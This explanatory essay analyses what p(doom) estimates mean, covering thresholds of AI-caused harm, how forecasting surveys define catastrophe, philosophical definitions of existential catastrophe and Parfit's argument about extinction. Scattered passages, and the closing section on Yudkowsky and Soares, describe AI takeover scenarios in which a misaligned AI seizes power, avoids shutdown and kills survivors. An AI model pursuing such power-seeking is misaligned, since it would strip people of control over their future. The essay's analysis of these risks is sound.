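# Is AI doom a matter of degree? Thresholds of harm, their probabilities, and what incidents tell us

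## Two senses in which doom can be a matter of degree

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a disaster of the worst kind. AI researchers have shared these estimates for years, often without saying which disaster they meant. The practice reached the general public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade".

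Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Many people took Hubinger's reply for either a blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Hubinger then narrowed the claim in a follow-up, quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, where he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from a process in which AI systems build better AI systems. He did not explain how that would kill everyone, as the news site GDN Online noted.

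Within a day, Axios opened a story with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but only Coxon had given that date. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. The third researcher, Samuel Marks, gave "the next few years" as the timeframe for extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which covers more than extinction alone.

### Amodei's 25% and its retellings

Journalists often compare Hubinger's number with a larger one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he answered, "I really hate that term", and gave "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". His wording doesn't necessarily imply any deaths. The two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no room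 for a middling future, so Amodei was probably making a rough split between good and bad outcomes, with no particular level of harm in mind.

The slip started in the same article, which defined p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". Anyone who reads that definition and then the number will take the number as the chance of that outcome. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the 25% as the chance of a "society-ending disaster", and Windows Central wrote of "AI dooming us all". A year later Axios kept Amodei's original words but listed them among statements echoing Hubinger's position on human extinction. On the same day, and for the same outlet, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gave Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". The lower end may go back to an interview reported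 by Fortune (2023), in which Amodei saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". Over three years the percentages barely changed, but the event they described changed from something going wrong to the destruction of humanity.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) gave much the same treatment to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week. It quoted him on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and on the possibility that "most people could die". Both outcomes are dreadful, but neither is extinction, because some people would survive the second and a great many may survive the first.

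### Credence and severity

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. It is not a frequency, since nobody has observed many civilisations build superintelligence and counted how many died. Roughly, someone with a credence of 0.1 in an event considers odds of nine to one against it fair.

Much of the public alarm came from hearing the credence as a frequency. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Boeing's figure would presumably rest on tests and crash records. Axios explained in the same article that, inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The comparison is still fair in one respect, because a 10% credence that everyone will die is alarming however someone arrived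 at it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, gives a figure of 10% to 20% himself. According to Scribner, he told CNN that people who give such numbers are reporting a "gut feeling". Some critics would rather have no numbers at all.

Severity is how bad an outcome is. People measure it in deaths, money, lost control or permanence. It varies independently of credence, so a person can be nearly certain of a small disaster and give a tiny probability to an enormous one.

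"Doom is a matter of degree" has two readings. It can mean that belief in one fixed event comes in degrees, so that one person gives human extinction a 10% chance and another gives it 60%. Or it can mean that disasters themselves come in degrees, with a million deaths, a billion deaths and human extinction all on one scale. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary English. GDN Online described a debate that was moving from whether AI poses a risk to "how big that risk is", which could mean how probable or how severe. Someone who answers a 10% estimate of extinction with "AI will surely do some damage, it's all a matter of degree" has changed the subject from how likely extinction is to how severe the damage will be, probably without noticing.

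### One curve for both

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised people to drop the term, partly because it covers a dozen or more different probabilities. A commenter there suggested clearer quantities, among them the probability of a given drop in the world's population. Statisticians have a standard tool for this, the exceedance probability:

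G(x, T) = the probability that the worst AI-caused harm by date T is at least x.

Here x is the threshold, the smallest harm that counts as the event. "Worst harm" means the harm from the largest single disaster, so ten accidents with a hundred deaths each do not add up to one with a thousand. The definition alone implies that G cannot rise as x rises, because every disaster that kills a million people also kills at least a thousand. It also implies that G cannot fall as T moves later, because a longer period includes the shorter one.

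Take an invented person with the following credences for the period up to the end of 2036.

| Threshold x (deaths) | G(x, 2036) | Probability that the worst harm reaches this threshold but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 million | 30% | 25% |
| 800 million, about a tenth of humanity | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone | 1% | 1% (there is no higher threshold) |

The right-hand column comes from subtraction. The chance of a disaster that kills at least a million people but fewer than 800 million is G(1 million) − G(800 million), or 30% − 5% = 25%. The chance of one that kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors is 5% − 1% = 4%. Including the 50% chance that no AI-caused disaster reaches a thousand deaths, the right-hand column adds up to 100%. Adding up the middle column would be a mistake because each event includes the more severe ones, so the 1% for extinction is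 already part of the 5%, which is part of the 30%.

Suppose two colleagues, Ada and Ben, accept every number in the table, and a journalist asks each for a p(doom). Ada counts at least a million deaths from one technology as doom, so she answers 30%. Ben reserves the word for extinction and answers 1%. Ada looks like an alarmist and Ben like a sceptic because their answers differ thirty-fold, but they disagree only about what "doom" means. The journalist could have found this out by asking Ada for her probability of extinction. Conversely, if a third colleague gives 10% to extinction and a fourth gives 10% to a disaster with a million dead, they report the same p(doom) despite a large disagreement about the risk.

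We can also use the shape of the curve to interpret the real statements. Amodei's 25% is for things going really, really badly, which surely includes extinction, so his probability of extinction could be anything up to 25%, such as 20% or 0.1%. Hubinger gives extinction more than 10%, so he must give at least as high a probability to every smaller disaster by the same date. These figures don't show which of the two men is more worried about extinction.

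The number of deaths is a convenient scale, but it has one serious gap, which is that it leaves out loss of control. An AI system that took permanent control of the world without killing anyone would score zero, although according to Scribner some people count humanity's loss of control over society as doom. To include such outcomes, a forecaster has to either rank them against numbers of deaths, which takes a moral judgement, or draw a second curve for loss of control.

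### Drawing a line on a scale

Some people object that doom is a yes-or-no matter: either AI kills everyone or it does not. They are right about the event. Once a threshold and a date are fixed, say 800 million deaths by the end of 2036, the worst harm by that date will either have reached the threshold or not. Before then, each person has a credence that it will, which is the height of the curve at that point, 5% in the table. So severity and credence both come in degrees, although crossing a given threshold does not. A commenter on King's essay recalled the AI safety communicator Rob Miles remarking that most people start from a two-valued variable, so arguing over a range of numbers is already progress.

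A harder objection is that any line short of extinction looks arbitrary. Why should 800 million deaths be a global catastrophe when 799,999,999 are not? This is a version of the sorites, the ancient puzzle of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no amount of sand is a heap. Likewise, one death is not a global catastrophe, and one more death never turns a lesser disaster into one, so it seems that even eight billion deaths would not qualify. That conclusion is absurd, but philosophers still dispute where the reasoning fails.

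Forecasters can leave that dispute open. The difference between G(800,000,000) and G(800,000,001) is the probability that the worst disaster kills exactly 800 million people, which is practically zero. But lowering the threshold to a million raises the probability in the table from 5% to 30%. The exact threshold can therefore be a convention and still be useful, provided everyone in the conversation uses the same one. Similarly, nobody becomes wise overnight on their eighteenth birthday, but election offices need a fixed age to decide who can vote.

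The puzzle in its usual form doesn't apply to extinction, because there is a sharp difference between a few survivors and none. Whether that difference makes extinction a different kind of event from a very large disaster is a separate question.

### What a p(doom) has to specify

A usable p(doom) specifies an outcome, a date, what counts as caused by AI, and any conditions the number depends on. The curve includes the outcome and the date as its inputs, x and T. The other two depend on the definition of "AI-caused harm" and the speaker's assumptions, and people leave them out even more often.

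PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, published by a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, warns that speakers often give no time horizon, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Suppose Hubinger's figure were exactly 10% over ten years, at a constant yearly rate. The risk would be about 1.05% a year, and about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so shortening "within the next decade" to "this decade" more than doubles the implied risk through 2030. A constant rate is a crude assumption, since someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 would put most of the risk soon after it. Without a date, even this crude calculation is impossible, as Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* pointed out about a survey in which AI researchers gave a figure of 10%.

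It is harder to say which causes count as AI doom. PauseAI's definition includes an AI takeover, mass death from a biological weapon that AI created, social collapse after a cyberattack, and a nuclear war that AI brought about. In some of these cases, people might give the orders. If terrorists use a chatbot's help to make a pathogen, one forecaster will attribute the deaths to AI and another to terrorism, so their estimates of AI doom will differ even if they agree on how likely the attack is. King observed that some people use p(doom) to include nuclear war and climate change with no AI involved.

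A p(doom) may also be conditional, usually on AGI being built. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, and extinction by then a 20% chance if AGI arrives and practically none if it doesn't, the unconditional probability of extinction is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. That forecaster could honestly give either 20% or 10% as their p(doom). A critic who doubts that AGI will come soon would dispute the 50%, while one who thinks it will be easy to control would dispute the 20%. Christiano's warning was also conditional. Axios quoted him as expecting a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment".

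An estimate of p(doom) also depends on what people do about the danger, and speakers state that condition less often. Another commenter on King's essay complained that people talk about p(doom) as though it were a constant of nature, like the Planck constant, when an effective global system of regulation might make it a lot lower. A forecaster who expects governments to step in may report a low number and still think the technology extremely dangerous. Hubinger's statement gives an outcome and a date, which makes it more precise than most, but he did not say how much regulation or luck he assumed in his 10%.

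## The thresholds in use, from fifty deaths to extinction

A forecast can turn out right or wrong only if someone has defined the event it predicts. Researchers who collect forecasts about AI have defined many such events, with thresholds ranging from fifty deaths to human extinction.

The lowest threshold in the table below, an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions). The panel's ninth wave, covered in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), also asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The institute also runs the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk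 Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives one of AIRO's thresholds as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets its top level of harm at a million deaths. It reports a Delphi study by a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, read one another's anonymous reasoning and could then revise their ratings.

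Some of the higher thresholds are older. In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 forecasters considered the gravest dangers to humanity. The team asked separately about extinction and about the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years, as Karger explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, said it counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 follow-up by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, added a test for permanent collapse. A survey of AI researchers, summarised in Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, includes permanent disempowerment, meaning humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future.

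| Threshold | Wording | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | One AI-driven event with "the deaths of at least 50 people or $100 billion in damages" | LEAP, Forecasting Research Institute |
| 100,000 deaths | "100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages", added up over AI-related incidents | AIRO, Forecasting Research Institute |
| 1 million deaths | "more than 1 million human deaths", or "more than USD $100B damage", or "civilization-scale intangible harms" | Saeri and colleagues |
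| A tenth of humanity | Death, within five years, of more than 10% of "the people alive at the start" | LEAP, Forecasting Research Institute; AIRO and the 2022 tournament have "at least 10%" |
| Irreversible collapse | For a million years without a break, starting before 2100, either world output under $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or "a human population remaining below 1 million" | Rosenberg and colleagues |
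| Permanent disempowerment | "extinction or permanent disempowerment" | Survey of AI researchers, Globaia; AIRO has a separate question on disempowerment |
| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2022 tournament, Hadshar |

The rows are only roughly in order of severity. A higher death-toll threshold can never be more probable than a lower one. But disempowerment need not kill anyone, so a forecaster can think it much more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity without contradiction.

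### Thresholds that money alone can cross

An event can meet any of the three lowest thresholds in either of two ways. Under LEAP's definition, a cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage and hurt nobody would count, and so would a train crash that killed fifty people. Fifty deaths is a low threshold, since many airliner crashes kill more. The damage threshold is high for a single event, given that the FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in all of 2025. LEAP's forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and either could meet the threshold through damage alone.

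If a threshold's death toll and its alternative dollar amount represent equally severe harm, dividing the dollars by the deaths gives an implied price per death. This is $2 billion for LEAP ($100 billion ÷ 50), $100,000 for the Delphi study ($100 billion ÷ 1,000,000) and $2.2 million for AIRO ($220 billion ÷ 100,000).

LEAP's designers probably picked two recognisable signs of a serious disaster without meaning to value a life at $2 billion. Something similar seems to have happened on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two Metaculus questions, one with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion and one with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. The deaths rise tenfold and the money two-hundredfold, so the implied value of a life rises from $10 million to $200 million.

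| Question | Deaths | Money | Implied price of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Metaculus, lower threshold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| AIRO | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Delphi study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The prediction-market question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* explicitly counts each death as $10 million of damage, so deaths and financial damage can be added together. An incident with 60 deaths and $400 million of damage totals exactly $1 billion and meets the threshold. The same incident would not meet a threshold of either 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

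Financial thresholds matter when comparing surveys. The death tolls in LEAP and the Delphi study differ by a factor of 20,000, but the sums of money are the same, so a disaster that does only financial damage would meet both thresholds or neither.

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths, 30% to one with at least $100 billion of damage, and 20% to one with both. The chance of crossing LEAP's threshold is 40% + 30% − 20% = 50%, subtracting the 20% so that disasters that do both aren't counted twice. Suppose the same person gives 5% to a million deaths, and 4% to a million deaths together with $100 billion of damage. Leaving intangible harm aside, and using the same period for both, the chance of crossing the Delphi threshold is 5% + 30% − 4% = 31%. The probability of the deaths fell eightfold, from 40% to 5%, but the chance of crossing the threshold fell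 only from 50% to 31%, because the 30% chance of $100 billion of damage counts towards both thresholds. Anyone who saw only the 50% and the 31% would conclude that this person finds a million deaths nearly as likely as fifty. A figure for an "or" threshold is only an upper limit on the probability of the deaths it mentions. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that AIRO's figures for these thresholds "are not forecasts of deaths alone".

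The three projects also count harm over different units. LEAP asked about a single event, while AIRO adds up the harm from many incidents. The Delphi experts judged the harm from one kind of risk over five years, and an expert could easily read that as a running total. Only LEAP's question fits the exceedance curve for the largest single disaster.

The institute itself has compared figures for different thresholds. When it announced AIRO, it contrasted Dario Amodei's 25% with the LEAP experts' much lower estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity. It also misreported the 25% as a chance of human extinction, much as some journalists had.

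### The Delphi study's ten kinds of harm

Money and deaths are two of the ten kinds of harm in the Delphi study. MIT FutureTech has published the full scale, which runs from "negligible" to "catastrophic" for each kind. The top level includes the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, a "total surveillance state" and a global breakdown of truth and trust. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts were told to use the highest level that any one kind reached, so one kind of harm was enough to make an outcome catastrophic.

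The implied price of a death changes even within this scale. The level called "substantial" starts at one casualty or $1 million, and "severe" starts at about a hundred deaths or $100 million, so both imply $1 million a death. At "catastrophic" the price drops to $100,000. The scale also has no level for financial losses between $10 billion, where "severe" stops, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" starts.

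The top financial level is described as "economic collapse", but its lower limit is far too small for that. If a million workers each lost $20,000 a year for five years, the total would be $100 billion, enough to qualify. Those workers would suffer, but the world economy would barely be affected. An expert who relied on the description would probably give the level a lower probability than one who relied on the dollar threshold.

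PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* told readers that "catastrophic" was "not vague" in this study. The numbers are precise, but Saeri and colleagues concede in a footnote that the anchors at each level "might not be equivalent". For example, authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that some experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it was easier to quantify, and that experts may have pictured different routes to the same level. That they needed a common scale for such different harms and used the best one they could find is a fair defence of ranking 24 risks against each other, but a weaker one of quoting the results as the chance of a million deaths.

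### A tenth of humanity, collapse and 5,000 survivors

The threshold of a tenth of humanity does not include a monetary figure, which makes it much easier to compare across studies, but it is still a convention. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, observes that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition".

The five-year limit matters more than the small difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%". An AI-caused decline that killed 1% of the remaining population every year for thirty years would kill about a quarter of humanity, but it would never count because no five-year period would lose more than 5%. LEAP's wording, read literally, makes the threshold easier to reach, because it includes the nearly 4% of people alive today who will die within five years anyway, mostly of old age and disease. The forecasters presumably thought only of deaths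 from the catastrophe.

Irreversible collapse is a more demanding condition. *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts a collapse as existential only if it is both global and irreversible. A global collapse from which people recover is only a global catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues put numbers on this. Their economic test is a 99% fall in world output from its 2022 level of about $100 trillion, and their population test is a fall to about one person for every 8,000 now alive. They use a million years to stand in for "never" recovering, so no one alive today will be able to score the forecast.

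The team first wanted a definition closer to the philosophers' idea of a destroyed future, but one of the researchers later explained online that, after interviews with experts, they still had no satisfactory test for a permanent dystopia. Their numerical definition leaves out some outcomes that worry people most. An AI system that seized power might run a booming economy and leave billions of people alive, which would not count as an existential catastrophe under either test. One critic guessed that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes to expect from AI.

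Even the tournament's definition of extinction differs from the everyday one, because it counts humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survive. This hardly matters for forecasting, since very few imaginable disasters would leave some survivors but fewer than 5,000.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Philosophers had a broader category in mind, existential risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines this as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". If the threat comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's scheme includes three kinds besides extinction. In permanent stagnation, which includes unrecovered collapse, humanity never reaches the highest level of technology it could have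 achieved. In a "flawed realization", humanity does reach that level, but in an irreparable way that allows only a small part of the possible value. In the third kind, a civilisation reaches that level in good shape but later ruins its prospects.

*Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Toby Ord's shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides such catastrophes into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Both definitions depend on the word "potential", and it's not obvious what humanity's potential is or how anyone would know it had been lost.

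In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) looks for a definition that covers events about as bad as premature extinction. The simplest definition, extinction alone, would leave out a permanent worldwide tyranny, which may be about as bad. The word "premature" is needed because humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. The definition also should not count our descendants' gradual evolution into another species as a disaster.

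Whoever defines the term must then decide whether to judge the loss before or after the event. Judged afterwards, an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the future's value. This is hard to apply. If a dictator used AI to take over the world, people living under the regime could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened, because the regime might still fall. The definition also includes trivial causes. Helping a stranger across a road changes, by tiny steps, which people are later born, and if one of them founded a permanent tyranny, helping the stranger would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks one could accept this implication, but finds it a little strange.

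Judging beforehand avoids both problems. It uses expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V after C) > α × [E(V) − E(V after extinction)].

Here V is the value of the future, E(V) is its expected value before C, and α is the fraction of value that must be lost. The left side is the expected loss from C, and the bracket on the right is the expected loss from immediate, painless extinction. Greaves says that α could reasonably be 90% or 50%, and that a vague concept should have a vague threshold.

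This formula also helps with the choice between lost potential and lost expected value. Greaves concludes that "potential", sensibly defined, comes to the same thing as expected value. Greaves tests a different definition, the best future that is still possible, with a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. For illustration, suppose the expected value of the future is 100 before the takeover and 0 after extinction. If the rebels win, the future is worth 100 again; if they fail, it is worth 2. The expected value under the dictatorship is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or about 3. The takeover has destroyed 97% of the expected value, enough for an existential catastrophe even with α at 90%. Yet the best possible future is still worth 100, so under this definition humanity has lost no potential, which seems plainly wrong.

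The formula also has to separate causes from evidence. Suppose people learn that a dictatorship they had hoped to overthrow is permanent. Their expectations for the future collapse that day, but the disaster happened earlier, when the dictator took over. Greaves therefore prefers a version of the formula that counts what C would cause and leaves out what it would only reveal.

### Living well while AI takes the rest

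In one hypothetical case, AI takes permanent control without killing anyone. It leaves the Earth to humanity and uses everything else in the reachable universe for its own purposes. People are healthy, rich and free in their daily lives, but they can never settle other planets or take power back. This outcome meets none of the tests based on deaths or economic collapse, but it may still count as doom.

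Confining people to Earth looks like an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. He estimates that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ human lives over the next billion years, or about 10¹⁸ years of life. His lower bound for biological humans across the accessible universe is 10³⁴ years of life. People confined to Earth would keep about one part in 10¹⁶ of that, so the loss exceeds the threshold α whether it is set at 50% or 90%.

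Bostrom, however, uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include the AI systems. Ord likewise extends the word to any new moral agents that humans create. If the machines were conscious and filled the galaxies with lives worth living, much of humanity's potential might be realised without us. Bostrom's example of a flawed realisation is a future in which machines replace biological minds but have no conscious experience, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. The outcome is therefore an existential catastrophe if the machines produce little or nothing of value, but perhaps not if they produce a great deal.

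Many people would not call either version of the case doom. They compare the future with their present lives, and everybody in this future is better off. They don't feel the loss of galaxies that no human has visited. Some also object to the word "existential", because in ordinary English an existential threat is a threat to something's existence. Greaves has some sympathy, but answers that a broader concept still needs a definition, whatever its name. How to compare extinction with a very large disaster depends partly on how much weight the lost future deserves, which is a moral question.

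The choice of threshold can greatly change a reported p(doom). Suppose a forecaster assigns 10% to extinction, 50% to a comfortable life on Earth under AI control, and 40% to a future that humans steer themselves. This person's p(doom) is 10% if doom means only extinction, but 60% if it also includes permanent disempowerment. Someone who hears "10%" may well assume that humanity stays in charge in the other 90% of futures.

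In a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, respondents picked the mildest of eleven scenarios that they would still call doom. The scenarios ranged from rising inequality to mass suffering and extinction. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment, even though readers of that forum are more likely than most people to know Bostrom's definition.

This is still weak evidence. The 80% is about 17 people, who chose to take part. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 60% to 92%. The order of the scenarios was also a problem. The poll ranked a bloodless AI takeover as milder than a disaster that kills 10% of humanity but leaves people in control. Someone who follows Bostrom would probably rank them the other way round, and so could not have answered accurately, because choosing the takeover as the threshold would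 have meant calling the other disaster doom as well.

One commenter on the poll rejected most of the middle scenarios, arguing that in the real world, those who are powerless and in the way end up dead. Anyone who believes this expects disempowerment to lead to extinction, and so will give nearly the same p(doom) under either definition. The definition matters most to people who think an AI in control might let us live.

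## Whether extinction differs in kind from a very large disaster

A disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everyone can be placed on the same scale of severity. Many philosophers and AI researchers nevertheless think there is a break near the top of that scale, which makes extinction different in kind from a very large disaster. They may mean any of three things. A break in value means that the last deaths would do far more to make the outcome worse than all the earlier deaths combined. A break in reversibility means that humanity can recover from any disaster below some threshold but not from one above it. A break in probability means that outcomes in the middle are unlikely, because AI will either do limited harm or kill everyone.

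Nobody has to accept all three together. Someone can think extinction is uniquely bad and still expect that a disaster killing a billion people is much more likely. Someone else may care only about people now alive, and so see no sudden jump in badness at extinction, but still expect AI to kill either very few of them or all of them.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument that extinction is worse in kind than a very large disaster comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%, and asked which of the two steps between them is larger. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was "very much greater", though he expected most people to choose the step from peace to 99%.

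With a population of eight billion, going from peace to a war that kills 99% of people adds 7.92 billion deaths, and going from that war to one that kills everyone adds 80 million. Counting only deaths, the first step is 99 times as large. Parfit also counted the people who would never live. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, less than a second would have passed so far. Only the 100% war would rule out the rest of it, because survivors of the 99% war could eventually rebuild and continue.

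Parfit pointed out that people with very different values could agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because extinction would prevent future happiness. Others think the mere sum of happiness matters little and care instead about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would agree because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in the future.

The main objection is that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for nobody, and people who never exist have nothing taken from them. On this view, the 100% war is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but it is only slightly worse than the 99% war. Parfit (2017) called such principles "deeply mistaken", partly because they imply that nobody would act wrongly if everyone chose to have no children and so ended human history. Some people will accept that implication, since the choice would be voluntary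 and nobody would die early, and they will therefore reject Parfit's argument.

Extinction can be far worse than a very large disaster even if future people count for much less than present people. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, reconstruct Parfit's late view. On this view, every life worth living adds value without upper limit, but the benefit of coming into existence may count for less than an equal benefit to someone who exists anyway. Bostrom's lower estimate for the Earth's future was 10¹⁶ lives. If each counted for a thousandth of a present life, together they would still outweigh everyone now alive more than a thousand times over.

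If the total value of extra lives were capped, extinction might no longer differ in kind from a very large disaster. Parfit rejected capping the value of good lives in any one period while leaving the badness of bad lives uncapped. An enormous population could then count as very bad even if only one person in ten billion had a life not worth living. The argument for a difference in kind also assumes that the future would be good on balance. A utilitarian who expects more misery than happiness would have to reverse the argument.

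### Recovery and second attempts

Parfit's ranking also depends on whether the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild. Suppose they had only a 30% chance. The war would then destroy 70% of the future that people could expect under peace, and killing the survivors would destroy the other 30%. Even someone who cared only about the distant future would have to consider the war the larger loss. So Parfit's ranking holds, roughly, only if recovery is more likely than not. Otherwise, the largest loss of value may come well before extinction.

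Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible loss because nobody remains to rebuild or to learn from the mistake. After an AI disaster that killed a million people, the survivors could ban the technology or build it differently, but a safeguard against extinction has to work the first time it is needed. This argument doesn't depend on the moral status of future people, which makes it the most secure part of the case that extinction differs in kind.

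Like extinction, a permanent dictatorship or a collapse without recovery would rule out a second attempt. Among disasters with survivors, the prospects of recovery vary by degree. Rebuilding might take ten years or ten thousand, and the chance of success might be 90% or 10%.

### How people judge the last deaths

Parfit only guessed at what most people think. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's people, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. They then asked the participants who ranked the outcomes in that order which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

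The British sample had 1,251 people, of whom 257 saw this plain version. Of the 213 who gave the expected ranking, only 50, or 23%, found extinction uniquely bad. Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The last described that future as very long and better than today "in every conceivable way". The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran two versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause.

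| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras as victims | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good, long future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the US sample, responses to the sterility version did not differ significantly from responses to the plain version, but the other changes made a clear difference in both public samples. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the long term. Their change from 99% to 80% should, if anything, have made people more likely to agree with Parfit, because the first step then involved only four times as many deaths as the second, instead of 99 times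 as many. Even so, at least three-quarters of the public in the plain version thought the first step was worse.

The version with the very good future practically states Parfit's premises, including full recovery. Most people given this version accepted his conclusion, which suggests that many of those who disagree at first are overlooking or doubting a premise rather than rejecting his reasoning. About a quarter of the British group and a third of the American group still disagreed, and some of them may think that unborn people don't count. The experiments show what changes people's judgements, but majority opinion can't settle whether extinction is uniquely bad.

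*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer data from the United States and China. In each of three samples, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. The surveys did not repeat the comparison with near-extinction. But when Americans rated reasons why extinction would be bad, the strongest included the loss of all human progress, a duty to future generations, and the pain of those who die. People seem to recognise the long-term reasons readily once someone mentions them.

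### The case for a thin middle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a causal argument that extinction differs in kind from a very large disaster. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is its thesis. As Ethics Unwrapped quotes it, the claim covers any superintelligence that any group builds with "anything remotely like current techniques". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think people will lose control of a superhuman AI by default.

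This thesis implies very few outcomes between limited harm and extinction. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without the risk of being switched off, so an AI whose goals conflict with ours has a reason to take power. If it is too weak to defeat humanity, it will wait or fail early, and either way the damage stays limited. If it can defeat governments and armies, it can also kill scattered survivors, and it has reasons to, because they use land and energy and might build a rival AI. If a takeover stopped after killing 60% of humanity, we would need to explain why the AI stopped there.

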